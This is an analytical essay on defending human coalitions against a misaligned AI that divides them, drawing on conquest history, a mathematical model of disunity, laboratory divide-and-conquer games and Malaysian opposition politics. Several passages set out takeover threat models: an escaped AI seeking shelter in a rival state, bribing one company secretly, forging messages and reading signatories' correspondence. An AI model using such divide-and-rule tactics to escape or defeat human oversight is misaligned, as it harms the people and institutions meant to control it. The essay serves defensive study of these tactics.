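# Advance pacts and prebunking as defences against an AI that divides people

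## How a stronger actor divides its opponents, and what an AI could do with human rivalries

Divide and rule is the practice of gaining or keeping power over several opponents by stopping them from acting together. The divider can be a ruler, a company, a government facing an election or, in the case that worries some AI researchers, an AI. It only has to be stronger than the opponents who are still resisting after the others have dropped out, not stronger than all of them combined.

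A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It might be too weak to overcome humans who acted together, but strong enough to get its way if companies, states and publics kept fighting each other as they already do. Advance pacts and inoculation seem worth examining as defences. An advance pact is an agreement that the likely targets make, before the divider acts, about how they will respond. For instance, AI companies might agree to tell each other about any secret offer they receive from an AI. Inoculation builds resistance to persuasion by warning people and showing them a weakened form of the argument or trick along with its refutation, roughly as a vaccine exposes the body to a weakened germ. Psychologists call a warning or correction prebunking when it reaches people before the misleading claim does.

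No study has tested either defence against an AI that is trying to split a human coalition. The nearest evidence comes from laboratory games, opposition parties, public information campaigns, experiments with persuasive chatbots, and promises among companies and states. Applying any of it to a misaligned AI requires extrapolation, sometimes a lot of it.

### Three ways to split allies

One way to divide allies is to raise a wedge issue, a question on which they already disagree. Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, give the example of Keep America Beautiful, an American anti-littering charity founded by the packaging industry and its associates, including Coca-Cola and the Dixie Cup Company. It ran advertisements with the message that people cause pollution and can stop it. According to Park and Tegmark, this split the environmental movement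 between members who wanted to pick up the litter at once and others who thought litter was a distraction from the industry's reliance on wasteful packaging. The companies only had to keep the conversation on the question that separated their critics, which they could do without lying about litter.

The divider can also buy off one ally by offering it a benefit for abandoning the others. The Spanish conquest of Mexico is a rough example. According to Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the Spanish won over local peoples, signed treaties with them, defeated the Aztecs with their help and then broke the treaties. The example is rough because many of these peoples already resented Aztec rule, so they had little loyalty to give up.

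The divider can also make one ally falsely believe that another has already defected. Suppose two AI companies have promised each other to hold back a dangerous system, and one of them receives forged messages in which the other's staff prepare a release. Even if the company that receives them values the agreement and can't be bribed, it releases its own system because it doesn't want to be the only one that waited. The other company then has a real reason to leave the agreement and do what the forged messages falsely showed it doing.

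These methods call for different defences. Warnings work by changing what people believe, so they are most likely to succeed where the divider depends on people misreading the situation. A warning about a wedge issue can help people see who benefits from the quarrel and which trick keeps it going, but it cannot remove the disagreement, which was real before the divider exploited it.

A warning does much less against buying off, because an ally who takes a bribe may understand what is happening and prefer the money. A warning can still help an ally who wrongly trusts the divider to pay, and the Mexican case suggests that this exception matters. For other allies, the defence has to change what they stand to gain and lose, through penalties for deserting and shared gains that arrive only if the allies stay together. A pact can provide both, but it faces a commitment problem, because others doubt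 a promise when they can see that the promiser will later gain by breaking it. Courts solve this problem for ordinary contracts, but no court can compel rival states, so they need a self-enforcing agreement, one that each party keeps out of its own interest.

To counter false suspicion, allies need a way to check what each other has done, such as inspections or shared records. A general warning about forgeries is a poor substitute because it may lead them to dismiss true reports as well as forged ones, which would protect a real defector.

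A capable divider would probably combine the methods. An AI could secretly make one company an offer, then let the others find out. Even if the company had refused, its partners would have to wonder whether it had accepted, so a failed bribe would create distrust just as a forgery would.

### Why a misaligned AI might want humans divided

To pursue almost any goal, an AI would need hardware and electricity, and would need nobody to switch it off or retrain it. Humans control all of this at present, but no single group does. Companies own the data centres, governments can seize or close them, and voters can push governments either way. If an AI copied itself out of one company's servers, that company's government could order every data centre on its territory to delete the copies. But the order would have no force in a rival state whose leaders hoped to profit from keeping one. The AI would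 need only one willing host, so containing it would require everybody's cooperation.

Such a system could therefore use existing rivalries without having to create any. They would give it parties to approach and something to offer them. This reasoning about incentives assumes an AI that has lasting goals of its own and plans around human opposition. It doesn't show how likely such an AI is.

In an essay on the site of AI Impacts, a research group, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo looked for historical cases in which a small force had done something similar. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, against an empire of several million people. By the final assault on the capital, Tenochtitlán, in May 1521, he had roughly 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers,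 during a civil war and a plague. He took the emperor hostage, ruled through him, killed him, and then joined with some of the Inca generals to take Cuzco.

The Portuguese commander Afonso is perhaps the most useful example of the three, because the usual explanations fit his case least well. Between 1506 and 1513 he seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand men. His opponents were technologically advanced and in several battles had more cannons than he did. Neither plague nor civil war helped him, but like the other two he exploited local conflicts to gain allies, and Kokotajlo considers those allies crucial to his success.

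Kokotajlo attributes the conquerors' success to somewhat better technology combined with somewhat better strategy and diplomacy. He thinks their strategy and diplomacy were better because they had done this sort of thing before and the people they met had not. He concludes that an AI takeover could begin with one group of humans with AI advisers fighting another group, rather than with humans fighting robots. The advisers could end up as the real rulers, using the humans who obey them to put down those who do not.

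Kokotajlo says at the start that he is not a historian and had not investigated the cases in detail, and he adds that one set of cases proves nothing about AI. He had not heard of Afonso until the morning he began writing. When readers objected that he had neglected disease, he conceded that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. He later withdrew that concession after reading what he describes as three giant history books, though a specialist might still disagree with him.

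The essay also asks why no local ruler played the Spaniards off against each other, even though the conquerors were themselves disunited. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and Pizarro ended up in a civil war with his fellow conquerors. Kokotajlo thinks diplomatic skill is part of the answer but that most of it lies elsewhere, perhaps in the Spaniards having been united in the ways that counted. He more or less admits that this is a guess. Still, the Spanish example shows that rivalries inside a camp are not enough to make it lose. An opponent must also be able to use them, and the camp must lack whatever held the Spaniards together when it mattered.

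The Spanish betrayed their allies only after helping them against an enemy they hated, so joining Cortés may well have looked like the better deal at the time. A pact to keep the Tlaxcalans, his main allies, from joining him would have had to offer them something better than Aztec rule.

### A model of what division costs

Park and Tegmark, researchers in MIT's physics department, model the advantage of unity mathematically. They treat a conflict as a series of battles along a line between your side, which has m parts, and an opponent with n parts. Each battle you win moves the front one step towards the opponent, and each one you lose moves it one step back. You win the war when the front is n steps ahead of where it began, and you lose when it is m steps behind.

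The important assumption concerns strength. Your side has a fixed total, which its m parts divide equally among themselves. The opponent has s times that total, and its n parts divide it in the same way. Only one part from each side fights in any battle, and the odds follow the strength of those two parts. The odds against you in a single battle are therefore sm/n to 1. From this and a standard result about gamblers who bet until they are ruined comes the chance q that your side wins the war:

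q = (1 − (sm/n)^m) / (1 − (sm/n)^(m+n)), when sm/n is not 1.

When sm/n is exactly 1, every battle is a coin toss and q is m/(m+n).

Suppose your opponent is twice as strong as your side (s = 2) and fully united (n = 1). If your side is also united, a single battle settles the war at odds of 2 to 1 against you, so your chance of winning, q, is 1/3. If your side splits in two, each half faces odds of 4 to 1 and wins a battle with probability 1/5, but you can lose one battle and still be in the war. To win the war, you must either win the first battle (1/5), or lose it (4/5), win the next (1/5) and then win from your starting position. That gives q = 1/5 + (4/25)q, so q is 5/21, or about 0.24. This is lower than 1/3 because the second chance doesn't make up for fighting each battle with a weaker army.

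| Parts on your side (m) | Chance of winning one battle | Chance of winning the war (q) | q if every part could fight at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.47 |

The only change in the last column is that each part brings the side's whole strength to its battle, so the chance of winning a battle stays at one third however many parts there are. Division then helps the side, because it adds chances to recover without lowering the chance of winning each battle. So the harm from disunity in this model comes from the rule that splitting a movement splits its strength. That rule fits money and volunteers reasonably well, but it fits rather badly for a state's control over the data centres on its own soil, which does not shrink when the state quarrels with a neighbour.

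Unity is also not always best under the original rule. Against a united opponent with a fifth of your strength (s = 0.2), q is 0.83 for one part and 0.90 for two. Park and Tegmark therefore prove only that against a sufficiently strong opponent (s above some threshold), complete unity gives the best chance, and the chance falls towards zero as the number of parts grows.

If unity is so valuable against a strong opponent, why do movements stay split? Park and Tegmark's answer is that uniting costs something now and pays later. Each member who agrees to a larger coalition pays an up-front cost c. If the movement wins, each member receives a benefit b in every later period, and members value a benefit less the further off it lies, at a discount rate r. The whole stream of benefits is worth b/(e^r − 1) today. Any member can veto the merger, and a member will do so if

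(q(m₁) − q(m₀)) × b/(e^r − 1) < c,

where m₀ is the present number of parts and m₁ the smaller number after uniting.

In the example above, going from two parts to one raises q by 2/21, or just under 0.10. A patient member with r = 0.05 will accept if the benefit per period is more than about 0.54 of the cost. A short-sighted member with r = 0.5 will hold out unless the benefit is about 6.8 times the cost, even though both members face the same opponent and agree on every fact about it. This is a particular problem for advance pacts, because a pact requires members to bear the cost before the threat arrives, when a short-sighted member sees least reason to do so. A pact that provides some of the benefit early would work better with such members than one that only describes the danger.

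Mistaken beliefs can produce the same veto. A member who underestimates the harm of losing will set b too low. A member who wrongly thinks the opponent is too strong to beat will see no point in uniting. If they believe s is 20 when it is really 2, the gain from uniting seems to be about 0.02, and the merger doesn't look worthwhile. A member who takes victory for granted also sees little to gain. A divider could exploit any of these errors by talk alone, and here a warning might help. But a warning that dwells on how powerful the AI is could push its audience from complacency into defeatism, and in the model defeatists stay out of the coalition too.

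Park and Tegmark modelled a conflict between two human movements, not one between humans and a misaligned AI. One movement wants to confine AI to uses that assist workers, and the other works to have AI replace them. They quote industry leaders whose public remarks could encourage short-sightedness or defeatism, but note that the remarks do not prove an intent to divide anyone, and they call their historical support preliminary. Applying their formula to a misaligned AI extends it beyond the case they modelled. The algebra still holds, but the assumption that battles are fought one at a time may not. In the case of the escaped copies, a single state that offers shelter undoes the efforts of all the others, so disunity would do more harm than the formula implies.

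### Whether the sides would be human and AI at all

The discussion so far has been about an AI dividing humans, but future conflicts may not set AIs against humans. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Barnett thinks it more likely that no individual AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects unaligned AIs to join society, campaign for legal rights, and then pursue their goals by taking jobs and trading their labour for property. Since trade can benefit both parties, he thinks their effect on humans may well be positive.

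A sharper objection has come out of forum debate with Barnett. AIs will have different values from one another, just as humans do, so the likely conflicts are between mixed groups of humans and AIs. "Misaligned" would then no longer identify an enemy. An AI that serves North Korea is aligned with North Korea, and other countries dislike it because of whom it serves. Wars would start as they mostly do now, when the institutions that keep the peace fail, so on this view a pact of humanity against AI would target the wrong problem.

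The reply grants that each side may include both humans and AIs. A rogue AI would quite probably look for human allies, and the humans opposing it would use AIs of their own. But misalignment can still be the cause of such a conflict. If an AI escaped from its developer and then allied itself with a hostile state, the conflict would not have begun had developers been able to reliably build AIs that do what they intend. Settling human conflicts until the AI had nobody to join could also remove the danger, though this may well be harder than solving the technical problem.

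When a stronger actor succeeds in dividing its opponents, some of them fight on its side. Tens of thousands of local warriors fought beside the Spanish at Tenochtitlán, and an observer going by numbers alone would have called it a war among the peoples of Mexico. Spain's local allies still lost control of the country. Whether an AI's human partners would fare the same depends partly on how well AIs coordinate with each other. Kokotajlo expects them to coordinate well, even while they compete. AIs might bungle their deals as humans do. *Why do they collude with each other*, an online exchange about AIs making common cause, gives the first-pass answer that developers will keep making AIs smarter until they stop bungling them.

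A respectable argument supports Barnett's hope for peaceful trade. Many social scientists accept the point, raised in the discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, that war usually leaves rational parties worse off than a bargain would, provided they are well informed and able to negotiate. The commitment problem weakens this argument. An AI whose power grows every year will be able to demand better terms later, so humans have reason to doubt that it will keep to today's. Also, while it is still weak, an AI that wants coexistence would make much the same promises as one that is waiting to take over.

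The objection does affect how a pact should be written. A promise to oppose "the AIs" would be vague, and signatories would soon break it, since most of them will rely on AI systems for their own defence. A promise to oppose specific conduct is easier to keep and to check. It could cover secret offers to one signatory, forged evidence against another, or sheltering a system that has escaped its developer, and it could apply whether the party responsible was an AI, a government, or both together.

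## Laboratory games in which a leader divides two subordinates

After two allies promise to resist a divider together, the divider might pay one of them to stand aside. The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui have studied this tactic in a series of laboratory games with one leader and two subordinates. They based the games on the work of the political scientist Barry Weingast, including his 1997 article *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law*, on how citizens can restrain a ruler.

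### How a round works

The leader moves first. A leader who takes nothing earns 6 points, and each subordinate earns 8. The leader can instead take 6 points from one subordinate, the victim. Half of those points are lost. The leader keeps 2 of the remaining 3 and gives 1 to the other subordinate, the beneficiary.

Both subordinates see this and then decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to resist. Resisting costs a point whether or not it succeeds. The leader fails only if both resist. Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, use these payoffs for a round in which the leader takes from one subordinate:

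| What the subordinates do | Leader | Victim | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Only the victim resists | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Only the beneficiary resists | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The beneficiary earns 9 points by staying out, 8 by resisting alone and 7 by resisting with the victim, so resisting leaves the beneficiary with fewer points whatever the victim does. The victim would earn 7 points instead of 2 if both resisted, but can see that the beneficiary has no reason to join in. If both care only about their own points, neither resists, so a gift of one point saves the leader from losing everything.

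Together, the subordinates earn 11 points if they let the leader go ahead and 14 if they resist. If the victim could pay the beneficiary 3 points for resisting, both would be better off: the victim would end up with 4 points instead of 2, and the beneficiary with 10 instead of 9. The game doesn't allow such a payment, but an advance pact might, for example by having signatories compensate any member that turns down a bribe.

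A greedier leader can take from both subordinates, earning 12 points and leaving them 2 each. With no bribe, each subordinate does best by copying the other. They get 7 each if both resist, but a lone resister gets 1, so a subordinate who doubts that the other will resist stays quiet. Joint resistance and joint surrender are both stable, meaning that neither subordinate gains by changing course alone.

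Economists call an outcome an equilibrium when no player could do better by changing only their own choice. If the players are selfish, a single round of the game has three equilibria: the leader takes from both subordinates, only the first, or only the second, and in each case nobody resists. A round in which the leader takes nothing isn't an equilibrium, because the leader could earn 8 instead of 6 by dividing the subordinates.

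### Why meeting again helps both sides

Weingast's answer relies on rulers and citizens interacting repeatedly. In Cason and Mui's restatement, each subordinate resists every transgression as long as the other has always done so, and permanently stops resisting once the other fails to resist one. The leader takes nothing while both subordinates keep resisting, but if either fails to resist, the leader takes from both in every later round.

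A beneficiary who accepts the bribe now earns 9 points in this round and 2 in every later one, while one who resists earns 7 in this round and 8 in every later one. Resisting therefore means giving up 2 points in this round to gain 6 in each later round. If a point in the next round is worth δ points in this one, the later gains are worth 6δ/(1 − δ), which is more than 2 whenever δ is above 1/4. Most people are more patient than that. Even the short-sighted member in Park and Tegmark's example, with a discount rate of 0.5, has a δ of about 0.61.

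This would be a self-enforcing agreement, but even patient players may not reach it. If everyone expects the leader to keep taking from the same victim and the beneficiary to keep accepting, nobody gains by behaving differently, so this pattern can also last. An advance pact might help by settling which pattern the subordinates expect. That is an inference, since Cason and Mui did not give their players a written pact.

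Repetition helps the subordinates build trust, but it also lets the leader punish whichever of them resists. Cason and Mui point out that Weingast left out this use of the memory of past rounds. Suppose the leader takes from Anna and pays Ben, and Ben resists. In the next round the leader takes from Ben and pays Anna. Ben now needs Anna to resist in turn, and she may prefer the money. If Ben foresees this, he may accept the first bribe even though he would give up some money to stop the leader.

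### What happened when subordinates could talk

*Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (2007) reports Cason and Mui's first experiment, in which they regrouped the players at random after every round so that nobody could build a relationship. In some sessions the subordinates could tell each other whether they intended to resist. These messages were not binding, so selfish players should have ignored them. But the share of rounds in which the leader took nothing rose from 7 percent without messages to between 25 and 37 percent with them, depending on whether the subordinates wrote before or after the leader's move. (The lower figure seems to be for messages sent afterwards, as it matches the rate the 2012 paper gives for that version.) Some people will evidently pay to stop a leader whose conduct they dislike, and messages help them act together.

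The 2012 paper added repeated rounds. It covers 522 students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia, 144 of them from the earlier experiment. The instructions avoided loaded words such as "leader" and "victim", so "Person 1" chose an "earnings square" and the other two chose X or Y. Some groups of three stayed together for 50 rounds and others for eight. In another version, the experimenter threw an eight-sided die after each round and split up the groups when it landed on 8. Where messages were allowed, each subordinate could send only a private X or Y after seeing the leader's move.

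The table gives the averages after the first 20 rounds. "Joint resistance" is the share of attempts to divide the subordinates that both of them resisted.

| How long groups stayed together | Leader took points, no messages | Leader took points, with messages | Joint resistance, no messages | Joint resistance, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Eight rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
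| Random length, eight rounds on average | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Fifty rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

Repetition alone did little to deter leaders from taking points. Even in groups that stayed together for 50 rounds, leaders took points about two thirds of the time. In the random-length version, they took points less often, but the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Messages alone deterred leaders about as well as the best version of repetition alone, and the two together worked better than either.

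Joint resistance varied widely between sessions of the 50-round version with messages, from 0 to 88.9 percent. This is not surprising in a game with several stable outcomes, since some groups settle into resistance and others into surrender. The five sessions other than the highest averaged 9.1 percent, which is lower than the average without messages. The evidence that messages increase joint resistance in repeated play is stronger in the eight-round and random-length versions, where the difference was statistically significant. The resistance figures also understate how often groups succeeded, because a group has nothing to resist once the leader gives up trying to divide it.

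What the beneficiary said mattered most. Adding up the four versions with messages gives the following results for rounds in which the leader tried to divide the subordinates:

| Who said they would resist | Rounds | Both actually resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 461 | 0% |
| Only the victim | 1,107 | 2% |
| Only the beneficiary | 173 | 19% |
| Both | 571 | 59% |

Victims said they would resist in about 73 percent of these rounds and beneficiaries in about 32 percent. A beneficiary's promise is more informative than a victim's, because everyone already knows that the victim wants to resist, while a beneficiary who intends to keep the bribe gains nothing by pretending otherwise. Messages also kept victims from resisting alone, since a victim who heard that the beneficiary would not resist could give up and save a point. This suggests that a pact among AI companies would gain much more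 from a statement by whichever company the AI is most likely to favour than from declarations by the companies it would harm.

Even when both subordinates promised to resist, they failed to do so together about 41 percent of the time. Richer communication may reduce these failures. In *Rich communication, social motivations, and coordinated resistance against divide-and-conquer*, Cason and Mui (2015) let the subordinates write freely to each other, and joint resistance rose to 58 percent, from 15 percent with more restricted messages. The players in the free-form version could also state their intentions several times before deciding, but Cason and Mui attribute the gain mainly to the free text. In free text, a victim can give reasons, appeal to fairness or promise to return the favour, which isn't possible when the only messages are X and Y. This is a reason for the people who would have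 to keep a pact to talk regularly rather than just sign it.

Companies and states make decisions in groups, and groups might bargain more coldly than individuals. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, Cason and Mui (2015) replaced every player with a group. Leaders divided their subordinates, and subordinates resisted, as often as when individuals played, and communication still helped. This removes one reason to doubt that the results apply to organisations, though a laboratory group has no shareholders or voters to answer to.

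### When the leader reads the messages

In some of the 2007 sessions, leaders could read the subordinates' messages to each other. Cason and Mui found that subordinates wrote differently when leaders could read their messages, and that leaders used the messages to choose whom to take from.

The payoffs suggest how this could work. Suppose one subordinate publicly vows to resist and the other sounds unsure. Hearing this, the leader can take from the one who made the vow and bribe the other, because a victim's resistance is useless unless the beneficiary also resists.

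Leaders learned from what subordinates did as well as what they said. In nine of the eight-round games where the leader kept taking points for most of the rounds, only the beneficiary resisted the first attempt, and in eight of those the leader made the beneficiary the next victim. In another 13 of these games both subordinates resisted the first attempt, and the leader made the beneficiary the next victim in 10. Resistance still had benefits. In 30 other eight-round games the leader tried to divide the subordinates but eventually stopped, and in 26 of them the beneficiary had resisted at some point.

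Cason and Mui then tested games in which the leader could not tell the subordinates apart. They kept the same three people together but shuffled the subordinates' labels every round, so a leader could not identify a beneficiary who had resisted earlier. The subordinates could not send messages. The share of beneficiaries who resisted rose from 12.8 to 30.2 percent, and joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 percent. In games of the same length, messages had raised joint resistance only to 16.0 percent. Hiding who had resisted therefore seems to have raised joint resistance at least as much as letting the subordinates talk, although the experiment was not designed to compare the two.

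A divider can use a published pact to the extent that it reveals differences between the signatories. If every company signs the same promise on the same day, an AI learns little about which of them would waver. It learns much more from reservations, late signatures, opt-out clauses, or a press release in which one chief executive sounds keener than the rest. A sensible compromise might be to publish the common terms and keep individual conduct private. For instance, companies could announce that they will all report any offer from an AI, but send the reports to a body that conceals who sent them.

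A completely secret pact cannot deter a divider, because the divider doesn't know about it. In the 2012 paper, though, leaders who knew that the subordinates were exchanging messages but could not read them still took points less often. Messages that leaders could read don't seem to have been worse than silence, since leaders held back in at least 25 percent of rounds with communication and in only 7 percent without it. So publicity probably weakens a pact but doesn't make it useless.

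The harder problem is that an AI might read messages its opponents believe are private, since many signatories will use AI systems to write and sort their correspondence. Cason and Mui note that human leaders already have reasons to watch their subordinates talk, citing disputes over union messages sent through company email and China's requirement that microblog users register under their real names. They planned a further experiment in which the leader could pay for a chance to see the subordinates' messages, but a list of Mui's publications that runs to about 2019 does not include such an experiment. Until somebody runs it, it is probably safest for signatories to assume that a capable AI will see anything written on a networked computer, and to discuss their doubts about the pact in person.

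### Private offers and binding contracts

The leader in these games never speaks to anyone. The bribe is a move that both subordinates see, and the beneficiary can take the money and still resist. But an AI could privately offer one company a bribe in return for a binding commitment not to resist. No later version of Cason and Mui's game appears to allow this, but experiments on exclusive contracts come fairly close.

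*Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) studies a setting in which a seller pays buyers to sign contracts that stop them from buying from a rival. The rival enters the market only if enough buyers remain free, so the buyers do best if they all refuse. Letting the buyers talk made exclusion less likely and led to more generous offers when the seller had to offer everyone the same terms. When the seller could offer one buyer more than another, it responded to talk among the buyers with divide-and-conquer offers instead. Among buyers who could talk, exclusion was more likely when the seller could vary its offers.

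Something similar happened in Cason and Mui's games. In the first ten rounds, leaders who tried to take from both subordinates met joint resistance 69 percent of the time. After that, 95.5 percent of their attempts were against only one subordinate. Allies who coordinate well against open coercion may therefore push a divider towards bribery, and a pact that covers only threats would not protect them against that.

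Landeo and Spier also found that secret offers made it harder for the seller to shut out the rival profitably. One likely reason is that a buyer who sees another receive a generous offer may decide that holding out is pointless and sign for very little, which can't happen when offers are secret. Requiring AI companies to tell each other about every offer they receive could therefore backfire. If the others assume that the company reporting an offer will accept it, they may become less willing to hold out themselves, which would help the AI. A duty to report offers would work better if companies also had to refuse them and the others could check that they had.

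A party outside the quarrel may also help. *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure* (2012) added the potential rival to the contract game as a fourth player who could exchange messages with the buyers. The buyers then coordinated better, and the seller shut out the rival less often. In an AI case, a regulator or an insurer with a stake in the coalition's survival might play this role.

### How far the games reach

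The stakes were small. Students at Purdue typically earned 25 to 40 dollars for a whole session, so acting on their dislike of an unfair leader cost them little, whereas a company that turned down an AI's help might give up billions. In *Collective Resistance Under Authoritarianism*, an experiment with Chinese villagers, the masses could win a larger share from an elite only by protesting unanimously, and many participants decided whether to protest mainly by the size of the share the elite had offered them. Companies, too, would presumably be more likely to acquiesce if the bribes were larger.

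Cason and Mui's two subordinates also had no earlier quarrel. Real rivals may dislike each other enough to enjoy the other's loss, so a smaller bribe could win one over. The effect of adding more allies depends on how many the divider needs. If an escaped AI needs shelter from only one state, each additional signatory gives it another state to bribe, but a larger coalition can survive a few desertions if resistance can succeed without everyone.

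The most important difference between these games and the AI case may be that the leaders could not lie. Every player saw the leader's move before responding and learned what everyone had done at the end of the round, so false suspicion could not grow. Both subordinates resisted in 59 percent of rounds when both promised to, but in only 2 percent when the victim promised alone. An AI might therefore be able to make the victim give up by forging or blocking the beneficiary's message, which would cost it less than a bribe. Allies who rely on messages about each other's intentions would need a way to confirm who sent them.

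## Malaysia: the dispute over Islamic law and the opposition agreement of 2018

Malaysia's opposition parties seriously disagreed over whether the country should become an Islamic state or apply Islamic criminal law, unlike the two subordinates in Cason and Mui's games, who had no quarrel until the leader created one. The parties formed three coalitions between 1999 and 2018, and each had to find a way to work around this dispute while the government tried to deepen it.

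The incumbent was the National Front, a coalition dominated by the United Malays National Organisation (UMNO). The coalition and its predecessor had ruled for more than half a century. Malaysia in these years was an electoral authoritarian regime, meaning that the government held multiparty elections but tilted them heavily in its own favour. In 2013 the opposition won 51 percent of the vote, but the National Front kept 133 of the 222 seats in parliament, largely because of how the election commission had drawn the districts.

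More than 60 percent of Malaysians are Muslim. By ethnicity, nearly seven in ten are Malay or belong to another indigenous group, just over a fifth are Chinese, and just under a tenth are Indian. The opposition needed votes from all these groups to win nationally, but the parties that could attract those votes disagreed about religion.

| Party | What it stands for | 1999 coalition | 2008 coalition | 2018 coalition |
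|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | A secular state and equal treatment of ethnic groups; mostly Chinese and Indian supporters | Member | Member | Member |
| PAS | An Islamic state | Member | Member | Outside |
| PKR | Multi-ethnic and centrist; the party of Anwar Ibrahim | Member | Member | Member |
| Amanah | Moderate Islamist breakaway from PAS | – | – | Member |
| Bersatu | Pro-Malay breakaway from UMNO, led by Mahathir Mohamad | – | – | Member |

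### Why the parties allied at all

*Opposing Power* (Ong, 2022), a study of opposition parties in East and Southeast Asia, distinguishes two things an opposition alliance can do. It can divide the electoral districts among its parties so that only one opposition candidate faces the incumbent in each. It can also run a joint campaign with a common manifesto or leader.

Opposition parties in Malaysia divided up districts fairly easily because they wanted different ones. From 1990 they followed a rule of thumb, which one opposition leader described to Ong. The DAP took districts where Malays were less than about 45 percent of voters, PAS took those where they were above 60 percent, and a centrist party took most of the rest. DAP and PAS leaders therefore hardly had to bargain with each other, even though they disagreed about Islam.

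The rule failed where nobody knew which party was more popular. Before a state election in Sarawak in 2016, the DAP and PKR both claimed six newly created districts. They commissioned a poll from an independent firm without agreeing what it should measure. The poll found the DAP ahead in five of the six districts, but PKR objected that the questions had covered only the parties and not their candidates. Neither side gave way, and the National Front won 72 of the state's 82 seats.

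A joint campaign is harder for parties to accept, since each has to appear beside people its own supporters dislike. In Ong's account, leaders accept this when they believe that the incumbent can be beaten and that none of them can do it alone. Each Malaysian alliance followed a public crisis in the ruling party. The 1999 coalition formed after the Asian financial crisis and the sacking of Anwar Ibrahim, the deputy prime minister. The 2018 coalition formed after reports that billions of dollars had been diverted from the state fund 1MDB, and after Mahathir, a former prime minister, had left UMNO. In Singapore the ruling party never looked beatable, and its opponents divided districts among themselves but never built a full alliance.

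Ong draws partly on interviews with opposition leaders. Those who explained the 1999 alliance were looking back almost two decades, so they may have made their reasons sound tidier than they were. But if Ong is right, an early pact against a misaligned AI will be hard to get. The Malaysian parties allied against a government they had known for decades, at moments when it looked weak. Companies and states would have to sign before they had faced the AI, and if they thought it unbeatable, they would have as little reason to ally as Singapore's opposition parties had.

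### The coalition of 1999

The DAP, PAS and PKR published a common manifesto before the November 1999 election. It promised human rights, independent courts and a limit on the prime minister's terms, and left out PAS's goal of an Islamic state.

The parties understood this omission differently. In his speech *DAP's pull-out from Barisan Alternative* (Lim, 2001), the DAP's chairman, Lim Kit Siang, explained why his party had left. He said the manifesto bound every member to uphold the principles of the constitution, which ruled out an Islamic state. PAS had agreed to campaign on other things but had not given up its goal.

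The government exploited this gap. Ung (1999) reported in *Malaysia's top opposition leader resigns* that Mahathir, then prime minister, repeatedly warned that PAS would crush the religious freedom of the Chinese and Indian minorities. Full-page newspaper advertisements predicted chaos and the rise of radical Islam. Chinese voters deserted the DAP in large numbers because of the alliance, and Lim lost his own seat by 104 votes. The DAP won 10 seats by Ung's count and 11 by Ong's, a few more than before, but all three of its top leaders lost. Its ally PAS made the largest gains, winning 27 seats and control of a second state.

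Once PAS governed two states, its leaders spoke more openly about an Islamic state. Lim responded in July 2001 by demanding, in *Any proposal to salvage the Barisan Alternative*, that the coalition tell voters clearly that it was not asking them to support one. The PAS president refused in August, and the next day Lim issued a statement titled *PAS' disagreement that "A vote for BA is not a vote for Islamic State"* (BA was the coalition's abbreviation). The DAP's congress had already told its leaders to settle the matter quickly. A last meeting with PAS failed on 22 September, and the DAP left the coalition that day.

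It is unclear how much the government contributed to this. Politicians from the governing National Front had been attacking the DAP as a defender of PAS's Islamic state in Sarawak, where a state election was under way. Lim denied that the election affected the decision, and said his party had wanted to hold the last meeting weeks earlier. A political scientist quoted in Malaysiakini's *PAS arrogance drove DAP away* also blamed PAS.

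Mahathir made his best-known contribution to the dispute on 29 September 2001, when he declared that Malaysia was already an Islamic state. *DAP's opposition of Malaysia as an Islamic State* (Rajanthiran and Sivaperegasam, 2010) gives the same date. The DAP had left a week earlier, so the declaration could not have caused the break. But it did lead UMNO and PAS to compete over which of them was building the true Islamic state, while the DAP opposed both.

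PAS's refusal seems to have broken the coalition, but the government's 1999 campaign had already made membership politically damaging for the DAP. One of its leaders told Ong that years later the party still had a "massive phobia" of PAS because of the backlash among Chinese voters. It would have been hard to protect those voters by warning them about the government's tactics, because a good warning would have answered the charge that PAS wanted an Islamic state, and the coalition had no answer that PAS would accept.

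### The coalition formed in 2008

In March 2008 the opposition parties won 82 seats without a public joint campaign, and the National Front lost its two-thirds majority for the first time. The DAP, PAS and PKR then formed a coalition to run the five states the opposition now controlled. Unlike the 1999 agreement, this coalition gave them offices and budgets to share from the start.

DAP leaders also tried to persuade their own members to accept the other opposition parties. Ong classified 196 articles about the opposition in *The Rocket*, the DAP's newsletter. Between 2001 and 2004, about two thirds of them either criticised other opposition parties or explained why the DAP could not work with them. Between 2010 and 2013, only about 2 percent were negative, and more than 80 percent portrayed the allies favourably. In 2003 Karpal Singh, a senior DAP politician, had called PAS's plan for an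 Islamic state a threat to the constitution, but at the DAP's congress in December 2012 he called PAS an important friend.

The DAP went from 28 seats to 38 at the 2013 election, so working with PAS evidently no longer drove its voters away as it had in 1999. The articles may have helped, but five years of governing together could also explain the change. The question of Islamic law remained unsettled. PAS, under a more conservative leadership, kept pressing to apply it in the state of Kelantan, and the coalition collapsed in June 2015. The South China Morning Post reported that the DAP leader, Lim Guan Eng, had declared that the coalition no longer existed.

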